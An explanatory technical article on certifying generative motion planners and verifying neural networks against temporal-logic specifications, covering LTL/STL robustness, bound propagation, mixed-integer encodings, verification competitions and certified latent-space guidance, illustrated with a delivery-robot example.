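# Certifying generative motion planners and verifying neural multi-agent systems against temporal logic

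## What is a certificate for a learned planner?

A motion planner is the software that finds a path from a robot's current position to its goal. Classical planners search or optimise over possible paths. A generative planner instead uses a neural network, trained on example trajectories, to turn random noise and a description of the situation into a planned trajectory. It can use inputs that classical methods handle poorly, such as camera images or instructions in ordinary language, and can offer several routes for the same task. However, training does not guarantee that a new plan will avoid obstacles such as walls.

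A certificate is a claim, backed by a proof or a statistical argument, that the planner (or the robot following it) meets a stated requirement. Researchers use the word "certified" for guarantees that differ widely in scope, and two teams can both use it correctly even when their guarantees hardly overlap. Legal certification, in which an authority approves an aircraft or vehicle for use, is a separate matter.

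### From noise to a trajectory

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, define a planner as a map from a starting state, a goal and task data to a sequence of points for the robot to follow. Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, make the randomness explicit. In their notation, slightly simplified,

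x = G(z, y)

where y is the condition (start, goal, map), x is the trajectory, and z is the latent input, a random vector whose coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. After training, G is an ordinary deterministic function. The same z and y give the same plan every time, and all the variety in the output comes from the draw of z. That vector can be short or enormous: *LoRN* (2026), a paper on steering robot policies through their noise, gives 28 dimensions for a small diffusion policy and 506,880 for a large one that generates video.

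The noise lets the planner produce different trajectories for the same problem. The survey *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) notes that planning data usually contain several workable trajectories for a given problem. A network that returns a single answer tends to average them, and if some pass a pillar on the left and others on the right, the average runs into the pillar.

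Most work on certifying planners concerns one of three kinds of model. One is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs a generator with a critic. The critic measures how far the distribution of generated trajectories is from that of real ones, and training adjusts the generator to reduce the difference. The trained generator then produces a plan in one pass.

To train a diffusion model, engineers add Gaussian noise to real trajectories in many small steps until only noise remains, and fit a network to predict the added noise. To generate a trajectory, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step. The usual version also adds fresh noise along the way. A deterministic variant draws noise only at the start, so the whole chain is a function of one latent input. Giacomarra and colleagues used this variant because it made verification feasible.

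Flow matching replaces the denoising steps with a velocity field. Training picks points on a simple interpolation between a noise sample and a real trajectory, and fits the network to the velocity there. To produce a plan, the software starts at a noise sample z and follows the learned velocity from time 0 to time 1. *UniConFlow* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) formulates this as solving dx/dt = v(x, t) with x(0) = z.

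One plan sampled from any generative planner is weak evidence about the next. In *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a pretrained flow-matching robot policy repeatedly in the same scene, changing only the latent noise, and got both successes and failures. The policy generates motion in short chunks, and the robot's view after each chunk feeds into the next. Through this feedback, slight early differences add up over a long task.

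In four simulated tasks, Giacomarra and colleagues counted how many samples an ordinary GAN planner needed to produce 200 plans that met the requirement, then divided 200 by that count. The ratio was 0.08 in a U-shaped maze, 0.11 in a field of obstacles, 0.27 at a crossroads and 0.47 for a drone over a city. In the obstacle field, every training path met the requirement, so the violations came from the model. A bad sample is more informative than a good one because it refutes the claim that every plan is safe.

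*You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) describes a method that replaces repeated noise draws with one constant noise vector to improve performance. The planner then returns the same plan whenever it faces the same situation. However, there are infinitely many possible situations, and a good plan in one corridor does not guarantee a good plan in the next.

### Three requirements for a delivery robot

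Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with people in it. It must always keep at least 1 m from people, eventually reach a loading dock, and return to its charger again and again. Write d for its distance in metres to the nearest person, q for the distance to the dock and c for the distance to the charger, and count the robot as being at a place when it is within half a metre. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for properties of infinite sequences of states, and in it the requirements read:

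□ (d ≥ 1)

◇ (q ≤ 0.5)

□ ◇ (c ≤ 0.5)

The box stands for "always" and the diamond for "eventually". On an infinite path, □φ is true at time t if φ is true at t and at every later step, and ◇φ is true at t if φ is true at t or at some later step. The third formula is therefore true when, at every step, the robot is at the charger or will be there later. A robot that makes one delivery and then parks at the charger forever satisfies all three formulas, so they may not capture what its owner wants. LTL also has "not", "and" and "or", a "next" operator ○ for the following step, and an "until" operator U, where ψ U φ is true at t if φ is true at t or some later step and ψ is true at every step from t up to, but not including, that one. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) uses a version of LTL whose basic statements are linear inequalities over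 real-valued state variables. The three formulas above fit that version if d, q and c are among the variables.

In their definition, a system satisfies a formula only if every path from every starting state does. So if some plans reach the dock and others do not, the planner satisfies neither "eventually at the dock" nor its negation. Giacomarra and colleagues therefore use a satisfaction probability, the chance that a random latent input yields a trajectory that satisfies the formula.

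The first of the robot's requirements is a safety property and the other two are liveness properties. Informally, safety means that something bad never happens, and liveness means that something good eventually does. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made these ideas precise. A path that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. For example, a robot that has come within 0.8 m of someone has violated □(d ≥ 1) whatever it does next. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of behaviour, so a robot that has not reached the dock after a year may still reach it later. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) expresses this as the condition that for every finite sequence σ there is an infinite continuation ρ such that σ followed by ρ has the property.

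Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "The cargo door stays shut until the robot is at the dock" contains a safety property (the door does not open before the robot arrives) and a liveness property (the robot arrives). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They separated the two because they require different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, while a liveness proof needs a measure of remaining work that cannot keep decreasing forever.

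Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety property. "Reach the dock within 20 steps" is a safety property by the 1985 definition, because once step 20 has passed without an arrival, the violation is final. It is also a bounded property, meaning that a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether it holds. Hosseini and colleagues distinguish bounded from unbounded properties by syntax. A formula that uses only "next" (○) and the Boolean connectives is bounded. This includes "φ within k steps", which can be written as φ, or ○φ, or ○○φ, and so on up to k uses of ○. A formula with an unrestricted "always", "eventually" or "until" is unbounded, because it concerns all future time.

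All three of the robot's formulas are unbounded. A finite recording of a path can refute the first by showing one close approach, and can confirm the second by showing one arrival. No finite recording can confirm or refute the third.

That matters because a generative planner's output is finite. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built on large language models, defines a plan as a finite sequence and therefore judges it under a finite-trace version of LTL. In that version, "always eventually at the charger" is equivalent to "at the charger at the last step", because no step comes after the last one. A 30-point plan can pass that test without showing whether the robot keeps returning to the charger.

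### Scoring a five-point trajectory

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes properties of real-valued signals. Its basic statements have the form g(s(t)) > 0, where s(t) is the state at time t, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. Besides being true or false, an STL formula has a numerical degree of satisfaction, called robustness.

We compute robustness from the inside of the formula outwards, starting with basic statements, whose robustness is the value of g. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the smallest value over its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. For "ψ until φ", we take the smaller of φ's value at each moment when it might come true and the lowest value of ψ up to then, and we keep the largest result.

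Suppose the robot drives 3.9 m from its charger along a straight hall towards the dock, passing a person who stands to one side. Its plan has five points.

| Time | d (person) | d − 1 | q (dock) | 0.5 − q | c (charger) | 0.5 − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 4.0 | −3.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 3.0 | −2.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | −1.4 | 2.1 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 3.1 | −2.6 |
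| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.9 | −3.4 |

With the intervals filled in, the first two requirements become

□[0,4] (d − 1 > 0) ∧ ◇[0,4] (0.5 − q > 0)

The "always" part scores 0.3, the smallest entry in the d − 1 column. The "eventually" part scores 0.4, the largest entry in the 0.5 − q column. The robustness of a conjunction is the smaller of the two scores, so the plan's robustness is 0.3.

A positive score means the formula is true of the trajectory, and a negative score means it is false. A score of zero is inconclusive. The size of the score gives a margin within which the distances can change without changing the result. Here, the result stays the same as long as every distance in the table changes by less than 0.3 m.

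STL also needs a time interval for the charger requirement. One substitute is □[0,2] ◇[0,2] (0.5 − c > 0). It requires that, from each of times 0, 1 and 2, the robot is at the charger within two further steps. The inner "eventually" scores 0.5 at time 0, −0.5 at time 1 and −1.6 at time 2, so the whole formula scores −1.6 and is false. This doesn't show that the original requirement is false, since the robot may turn round at time 5. The five samples also don't show what happens between them. If a bystander stepped forward and back between times 2 and 3, the table would not record it.

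### What goes into a certificate

To judge a certificate, a reader needs to know what object it covers, which property it certifies, what model of the world it uses, how strong the claim is, and which assumptions it depends on.

A certificate can apply to the network, a single plan, or the motion that the robot executes. Giacomarra and colleagues certify a planner by confining its latent inputs to regions where every plan satisfies the formula. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) calls a generated path "certified-safe" after a correction based on a barrier function, which is a function of the state whose sign marks the safe region and whose permitted rate of change keeps the system inside it. Yang and colleagues require a certified trajectory to stay in the safe region, obey the robot's equations of motion from each state to the next, and use only commands that the motors can deliver. A path can easily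 be certified-safe in *SafeFlowMatcher*'s sense but fail these requirements, for instance by turning a corner more sharply than the wheels allow.

Recent papers discuss the gap between plan and motion. *Latent Barrier Steering* (2026) describes existing safe generative planners as intervening on samples or waypoints. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (2026) says that correcting a whole planned trajectory can make it inconsistent with the robot's dynamics, and presents a method that enforces the safety constraint only at the step the robot executes.

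The property consists of the formula and what its symbols stand for. For example, if d is the distance in metres from a person to the centre of a robot 0.6 m wide, the robot can satisfy d ≥ 1 while its side passes 0.7 m from that person.

A claim about motion needs a model of the closed loop, which includes both the agent and its environment, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Nath and colleagues write the next state as a function of the current state, the control command and a disturbance within a known bound. The reachable set at a given step contains all the states the system can be in at that step. Computing it exactly is intractable for nonlinear systems under neural control, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, which contains all those states and perhaps others. If the over-approximation stays clear of every obstacle, so does the modelled robot. If it touches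 an obstacle, the modelled robot may still be safe, because the overlap may contain only states the system can't reach.

The robot in the hall shows how the loop limits error. Suppose it starts within 0.1 m of the first planned point, and its wheels may slip by up to 0.05 m at each step. If it drives the planned distances without feedback, the error can reach 0.1 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.3 m by the last point, and it can keep growing on a longer route. A controller that removes half the error at each step keeps the error within 0.1 m, because the worst case after each step is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1 m. Moving the robot by 0.1 m changes its distance to a standing person or to the dock by at most 0.1 m. Since the plan's robustness is 0.3, the executed motion's robustness is at least 0.2.

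Claims about a learned planner have roughly four grades of strength. The strongest claims cover every case within stated bounds. The second grade holds with probability one under a stated distribution, so it permits exceptions of probability zero and no longer applies if the latent inputs come from a different distribution. The third holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a small chosen δ. Conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound the next one, gives claims of this kind. The weakest claim is that nobody has seen a failure.

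The same figure can rest on different grades of evidence. In the U-shaped maze, Giacomarra and colleagues report a ratio of 1.00 both for their certified GAN and for the same GAN under ordinary guidance, which searches for latent inputs with high robustness but provides no proof. For guidance, the 1.00 is only a test result, and the same method scored 0.72 in the crossroads environment.

Critics of a certificate tend to attack its assumptions. Yang and colleagues argue that SafeDiffuser, a 2023 diffusion planner with barrier functions in its denoising steps, loses its certificate at the first step because the guarantee requires a start inside the safe set and generation starts from random noise. This is disputable, because *Latent Barrier Steering* describes SafeDiffuser's guarantee as finite-time invariance, and a finite-time condition of the usual sort lets a sample begin outside the safe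 set if it enters soon enough. The question would then be whether the sample enters before generation ends.

Any proof by computer also presupposes a sound verifier, one that never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves or disproves every property of the kind it accepts. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Suppose the true smallest margin over a set of plans is 0.3 m. A sound but incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on that margin. A bound of 0.05 m proves the property, while a bound of −0.2 m leaves the answer unknown, even though the property is true. Complete methods compute the exact margin but usually need much more computation. Hosseini and colleagues show that the problem is undecidable in general for unbounded properties, so no verifier for the systems they study can be both sound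 and complete on all such properties.

### Two certificates for one robot

Suppose one team announces a certified planner for the delivery robot and another announces a certified delivery run. The left column below follows the pattern of Giacomarra and colleagues, and the right column follows that of Nath and colleagues, with the robot's details filled in.

| | Certified planner | Certified run |
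|---|---|---|
| Object | The planner, with latent inputs only from a verified region | The robot's motion while a controller tracks one stored plan |
| Property | More than 1 m from people at all five planned points, and within 0.5 m of the dock at one of them | The robot is in a safe region at every step and in the dock area at the last |
| Model of the world | One start, one dock, one map; people stand where the map shows them; no equations of motion | Equations of motion; start within 0.1 m of the plan; slip of up to 0.05 m per step; the same map |
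| Strength | Probability one under the restricted latent distribution | Every start and every slip within the bounds |
| Assumptions | Sound verifier; the robot follows its plan exactly | Sound verifier; correct equations and slip bound; accurate position readings |

The first certificate does not cover a wet floor, while the second holds there as long as the slip stays under 0.05 m. If the planner produces a new plan for the same errand, the first still applies but the second does not. Neither applies as it stands if the starting point moves across the room. The planner's guarantee is for a fixed condition, and Giacomarra and colleagues leave the extension to all conditions for future work. Neither model includes a person who walks into the robot's path, and neither property includes the charger.

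The second certificate has the advantage of covering executed motion, the only kind that can hurt anyone, but it covers just one stored run, and a robot making deliveries all day needs more than that. We could join the two certificates by adding a margin to the planner's, certifying it for 1.1 m instead of 1 m, and for 0.4 m from the dock instead of 0.5 m. If the controller then kept the robot within 0.1 m of its plan, every plan from the certified planner would lead to a safe delivery, provided people stand still. This argument needs a tracking bound that holds for every plan the planner can produce, but the reachable sets of Nath and colleagues each apply to a single fixed plan.

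## How does a program prove something about a neural network?

Both certificates for the delivery robot assume a sound verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the question that most verifiers answer. A user supplies a trained network f, a precondition P on its input and a postcondition Q on its output. The verifier must either prove that f(x) satisfies Q for every x that satisfies P, or find a counterexample, which is an x that satisfies P but for which f(x) violates Q.

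The oldest benchmark is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to an intruding aircraft, and selects one of five pieces of advice. One property to prove is that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict". Here P is a box in five dimensions. For a generative planner, P could be a box of latent inputs, and Q could be the condition that every planned point is at least 1 m from every person.

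Testing can't confirm such a property, and reading the weights rarely helps. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows two networks with the same layout and only three hidden neurons each. One outputs the larger of its two inputs, which a line of algebra confirms. The other has weights like 0.33 and 1.13, and Bollig remarks that what it computes is less clear.

A neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then applies an activation function. Verification research mostly deals with the ReLU, ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. If we know which side of zero every neuron's sum is on, the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But two inputs from the same box can put a neuron's sum on different sides of zero.

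### Propagating bounds

Hosseini and colleagues illustrate their methods on a small recurrent network, one whose output feeds back into its next step. At each step it receives two new inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and computes

y1 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

z(t) = ReLU(y1 − y2 + z(t−1)), with z(0) = 0

Suppose we want to prove that z is at most 2 after two steps, and also after three.

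Interval bound propagation replaces every number with a range and computes the resulting ranges through the network. The difference x2 − x1 lies between −1 and 1, so y1 lies between 0 and 1. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, and so does y2. The difference y1 − y2 is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1, so z(1) ≤ 1. The second and third steps also add at most 1 each, so z(2) ≤ 2 and z(3) ≤ 3. These bounds prove the property after two steps but leave it unknown after three.

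The slack comes from the subtraction. y1 can equal 1 only when x2 is 1, and y2 can equal 0 only when both inputs are 0, so no input produces both values. Interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each neuron and doesn't track that y1 and y2 depend on the same inputs, so it combines the largest y1 with the smallest y2. The feedback then carries the error forward and adds a new one at each step.

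CROWN, a method that many current tools build on, keeps track of the shared inputs by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. If a neuron's sum v lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, substituting these lines layer by layer until the bound is a linear function of the network's inputs. Only then does it insert the input ranges.

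In the example, the upper line for y1 is (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. The sum x1 + x2 is never negative, so y2 equals x1 + x2 exactly and needs no approximation. Subtracting gives

y1 − y2 ≤ 0.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 ≤ 0.5

so z(1) ≤ 0.5. Part of the slack has gone because x2 now appears in both terms and partly cancels. What remains comes from the upper line itself, which at x1 = x2 = 0 allows y1 to be 0.5 when its true value is 0. Each further step adds another 0.5. Linear bounds therefore prove z ≤ 2 after three steps, and even after four, but from the fifth step on they fail too.

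The program auto_LiRPA applies this procedure automatically to many kinds of network, including recurrent networks and transformers, the design behind language models. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes α to make the final bound as tight as possible. It would not help in this example because the upper bound on z never uses a lower line. Other tools propagate different shapes, such as zonotopes, which are like boxes but can have slanted sides and many pairs of parallel faces.

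### Encoding the network exactly

The alternative is to write the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets one variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If its sum v lies between l and u, then y = ReLU(v) is equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ v − l(1 − δ)

With δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = v. With δ = 0, the first and third force y = 0. To check the property after three steps, a solver maximises z(3) under the constraints for all three steps. A maximum of at most 2 proves the property. If the maximum is larger, the inputs the solver found are a counterexample.

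For this network we can do the solver's work by hand. If x2 ≥ x1, then y1 − y2 = (x2 − x1) − (x1 + x2) = −2·x1, which is never positive. If x2 < x1, then y1 = 0 and y1 − y2 = −(x1 + x2), which is negative. So z(1) = 0, and since the next step starts from the same value, z stays at 0 forever.

| Steps | Upper bound on z from intervals | From linear bounds | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
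| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

Bound propagation is sound but incomplete. The exact encoding is both sound and complete for a fixed number of steps (leaving aside rounding errors in the solver), but it requires a search over values of δ. Three steps of this network contain nine ReLUs, so there are 512 combinations.

### Branch and bound

The two approaches are closely related. If we let δ take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints above become linear, and the largest y they allow is u(v − l)/(u − l), the same upper line that CROWN uses. Linear bounds thus leave undecided which side of zero a neuron is on. Branch and bound settles this one neuron at a time, and only where necessary.

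Suppose we want to prove z(3) ≤ 1. Linear bounds only show that z(3) ≤ 1.5, so the verifier picks an undecided neuron, say y1 at the first step, and splits the problem into x2 ≥ x1 and x2 < x1. In both branches, y1 is exactly linear, y1 − y2 is at most 0, and z(1) = 0. The remaining two steps add at most 0.5 each, so z(3) ≤ 1 in both branches. This completes the proof with one split, without checking the other combinations.

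This is the core of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the developers' description of the tool. The β part builds the conditions from each split into the linear bounds, in a form that suits graphics processors. Cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that every real solution satisfies, tighten the bounds further. On smaller networks the tool can also use a mixed-integer solver, with α-CROWN supplying tight values of l and u.

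A verifier can also split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Halving the ranges of x1 and x2 gives four boxes, and computing plain intervals on each box lowers the bound on z(1) from 1 to 0.5. This works well with two inputs, or with ACAS Xu's five, but halving every range once for the 28 latent coordinates of the small diffusion policy in *LoRN* would produce about 268 million boxes. PyRAT, the tool in third place, therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

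Hosseini and colleagues combine the methods in the opposite direction, using quickly computed bounds to shrink the exact program before solving it. Since intervals show that x1 + x2 is never negative, y2 needs no δ, and the 512 combinations fall to 64. They tested this on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing in wind, using a controller with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. They checked whether the craft's tilt is below a given angle at step t. Bounds alone were enough for the first two steps, taking at most 0.1 seconds, but were never enough from step 4 on. At step 10, the combined method took between 396 and 553 seconds, depending on the angle, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for the exact encoding alone. The paper describes the speed-up at larger steps as around an order of magnitude, but these figures give a factor of about four. An older method, which unrolls the recurrent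 network into one long ordinary network, exceeded the 10,000-second limit from step 6 on.

### Why no verifier is fast on every network

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast method for deciding every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

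For the checking half, once we know which side of zero each neuron is on, what remains is a linear program. For the other half, we can build logic out of ReLUs. When a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", 1 − a computes "not a", and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) computes "a or b". Network inputs can be any number between 0 and 1, but a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, so we can rule out everything in between by requiring the network to output this expression and the output to be zero. We can therefore turn any logical formula into a network that has a counterexample exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the standard NP-complete problem.

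Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is hard even for simple networks with a single hidden layer. These are worst-case results, so they don't determine how long a verifier will take on a particular trained network.

For recurrent networks, the number of steps matters more than the number of neurons. If the number of steps is fixed, the exact encoding needs one copy of the network's variables per step, and Hosseini and colleagues prove that the problem remains decidable. It becomes undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited. Bollig treats one such case, the emptiness problem, which asks whether a recurrent network accepts any input sequence. It is undecidable because a hidden state with unlimited precision can store unlimited information in its digits. The network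 can therefore imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever reach a given state. The undecidability of unbounded LTL, mentioned in the previous section, is a similar limit.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves a similar result for transformers. Whether a transformer encoder accepts any input at all is undecidable in the idealised form that theorists usually study. With fixed-width arithmetic, as on any real computer, the question becomes decidable, but some cases still need exponential time or worse.

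Verifying recurrent networks is also decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, because the networks then have finitely many states. But a controller with 64 hidden values of 32 bits each has 2^2048 possible memory states, far too many to enumerate.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Published figures range from a few hundred neurons to tens of millions. Both can be accurate because they refer to different questions and are often in different units.

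The large figures come from problems in which the network runs once. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. The 2026 competition had thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 individual problems. Its largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, while a network from a benchmark on the stability of controllers had 275 parameters. The organisers set problems on networks of these sizes, but the tools did not necessarily solve them.

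The competition may also count a property as "proved" without a sound proof. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if its counterexample works, so a false proof that no rival refutes would still earn points. One entrant, SobolBox, bases its positive answers on samples, and its developer calls them "high-confidence but unsound". Two others include a probabilistic method, conformal prediction. Two researchers had the coding agent Claude Code write the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months, which makes independent checks of its answers especially useful.

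The small figures come from closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, each with a neural controller steering a simulated physical system. The controllers whose sizes are reported have between 60 and 512 hidden neurons. The table compares two problems from each competition, and its closed-loop results come from CORA, one of the four tools.

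| Problem | Network | Input region | Runs of the network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million parameters | About 150,000 inputs | 1 | 18 problems set |
| Image generator (cGAN) | Up to 68 million parameters | 5 inputs | 1 | 21 problems set |
| Quadrotor reaching a height and staying there | 192 hidden neurons | Each position and velocity within 0.4 of zero | 50 | Proved in 33 seconds |
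| Spacecraft docking below a speed limit | 512 hidden neurons | A square 36 m wide, with a range of velocities | 40 | Unknown after 95 seconds |

Part of the gap comes from comparing neurons with parameters. The docking controller's 512 neurons correspond to about 68,000 parameters, because every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. VGGNet16 still has about 2,000 times as many parameters.

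The size of the input region matters more. A typical property of an image classifier is robustness, which covers only images within a small distance of one given image. In a region that small, many neurons stay on one side of zero and need no splitting. In the recurrent example, if x1 stays between 0.1 and 0.2 and x2 between 0.8 and 0.9, then y1 is at most 0.8 and y2 at least 0.9, so plain intervals prove z = 0 after any number of steps. The same method failed after three steps on the full box. In the competition's CartPole problem, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. CORA proved the property only after shrinking the starting range to 40% in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

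The number of steps also matters, because a closed-loop verifier uses its over-approximation from one step as the input region for the next. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vancomycert*, a study of a neural controller for antibiotic doses, that the errors compound. In the docking problem, the simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew so large that the tool could neither prove nor refute the property. The verifier also has to approximate how the spacecraft or drone moves between commands, which adds more error.

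Even with all of this fixed, a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The ARCH competition includes a problem in which a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, with two controllers of identical shape. One was trained in the ordinary way, and CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify it. The other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single ones, and verification took 2.3 seconds.

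These results are mixed for generative planners. The image generator in VNN-COMP is a GAN whose inputs are a distance and a short noise vector, so it resembles a GAN planner with a short latent input. It shows that such a network can be within reach of current tools even with tens of millions of parameters. A diffusion planner of the same size is harder to verify because the verifier has to follow the network through every denoising step, and slack can build up over those steps as it does in a closed loop.

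These methods still cannot verify much larger models. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, say that formal verification has severe scaling problems when applied directly to large foundation models, the general-purpose networks that increasingly supply perception and planning in robots. They also identify a specification problem, which faster verifiers would not solve. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, likewise describes strong bounds on language models as difficult to achieve in practice.

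## Can a generative planner be restricted to plans that provably satisfy a formula?

Giacomarra and colleagues call their method certified guidance. It confines a planner's latent inputs to verified regions and builds on guidance, a common way to steer a generative model without retraining it.

### Guidance without a proof

Guidance needs a reward function R that scores finished plans. STL robustness is a natural choice for a temporal requirement because a program can compute how a small change in the latent input would change it. With the condition y fixed, the aim is to find

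z* = arg max R(G(z, y))

by gradient ascent. The program starts at a random z, moves a short way in the direction that raises the score fastest, and repeats.

Suppose a toy planner for the delivery robot has two latent coordinates, where z1 controls how widely the robot swings round the person and z2 controls how far from the dock it stops. Let the clearance margin be 0.3 + 0.4·z1 and the dock margin 0.4 − 0.2·|z2|. At z = (0, 0) the margins are 0.3 and 0.4, the same as those of the five-point plan scored earlier. A draw of (−1, 1) gives margins of −0.1 and 0.2. The robustness is the smaller of the two, −0.1, and the robot passes too close to the person. Gradient ascent first raises z1 to increase the smaller margin, then shrinks z2 as well. It ends near (0.25, 0), where both margins are 0.4.

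With a diffusion planner, engineers can also add the gradient at every denoising step. Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, use the update

new actions = denoised actions + λ · (gradient of J) + fresh noise

where λ sets the strength of the guidance. Their policy outputs only actions, so a second learned network, a world model, predicts the states that would follow, and J is the robustness of that prediction. In simulation, a robot had to drop a can into a box while keeping it within 5° of upright. Over 50 runs, the policy tilted the can too far in 84% without guidance and in 4% with it, and it completed the task every time. Ranking sampled candidates by the same robustness score hardly helped, with 82% violations.

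Two of the 50 guided runs still failed, and the method does not rule out such failures. Gradient ascent can stop at a point where every small change lowers the score, even though better plans exist elsewhere. The formula may also be impossible to satisfy on the given map. The guidance strength is also hard to set. *Risk-Guided Diffusion*, a 2025 paper on robot navigation in space, reports that weak guidance allows constraint violations while strong guidance eliminates valid options.

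Guidance is least informative at the start of generation. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) analyses constraints that a sample either meets or fails. The ideal guidance follows the gradient of log h, where h is the probability that the current noisy sample will end up meeting the constraint. At the start, the sample is almost pure noise and h is nearly the same everywhere, so its gradient carries little information. The added noise causes this, so a better estimate of h would not remove the problem.

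In *Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic*, Bonin, Giacomarra and colleagues (2026) warn that searching the latent space for maximum robustness alone can also push z into the tails of the normal distribution, where the output may no longer resemble the training data. To discourage this, they subtract from the objective a penalty proportional to the squared length of z.

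### A new distribution over latent inputs

Certified guidance replaces the search for one good latent input with a search for whole regions of them. Let p be the original latent density and φ the formula. Giacomarra and colleagues look for a new density pφ under which every plan satisfies φ,

Pr(G(z, y) satisfies φ) = 1 when z is drawn from pφ

and which keeps the relative likelihoods of any two latent inputs a and b that it can still produce:

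pφ(a) / pφ(b) = p(a) / p(b)

A solution is to find a set B of latent inputs whose plans all satisfy φ, cut p down to that set, and rescale:

pφ(z) = p(z) / p(B) for z in B, and 0 elsewhere

Here p(B) is the probability that an ordinary draw lands in B. Dividing by one constant leaves all the ratios unchanged.

The largest possible B contains every latent input whose plan satisfies the formula, so its probability is the planner's satisfaction probability. In the toy planner, this set is z1 > −0.75 and |z2| < 2, with probability 0.74. Finding the largest set is generally infeasible for a real network, so the method builds a smaller one from boxes.

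The paper argues that the second condition ensures pφ captures the original distribution. This claim seems too strong, because the condition constrains only latent inputs inside B and sets no minimum size for B. For example, one tiny box around a single good latent input meets both conditions.

### Growing the boxes

The algorithm draws a random latent input, runs gradient ascent to reach a point with high robustness, and places a small box around it. In the experiments, the box initially extends 0.01 either side of the point in every coordinate. If the verifier proves that every plan from the box satisfies the formula, the program widens the box by another 0.005 on each side and verifies again. It keeps the largest box that passes. Then it starts again from a new random point, and it stops growing a box that would overlap an earlier one. (The printed pseudocode would discard every box, because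 after the growth loop it tests the enlarged box that has just failed. The text makes the intention clear.)

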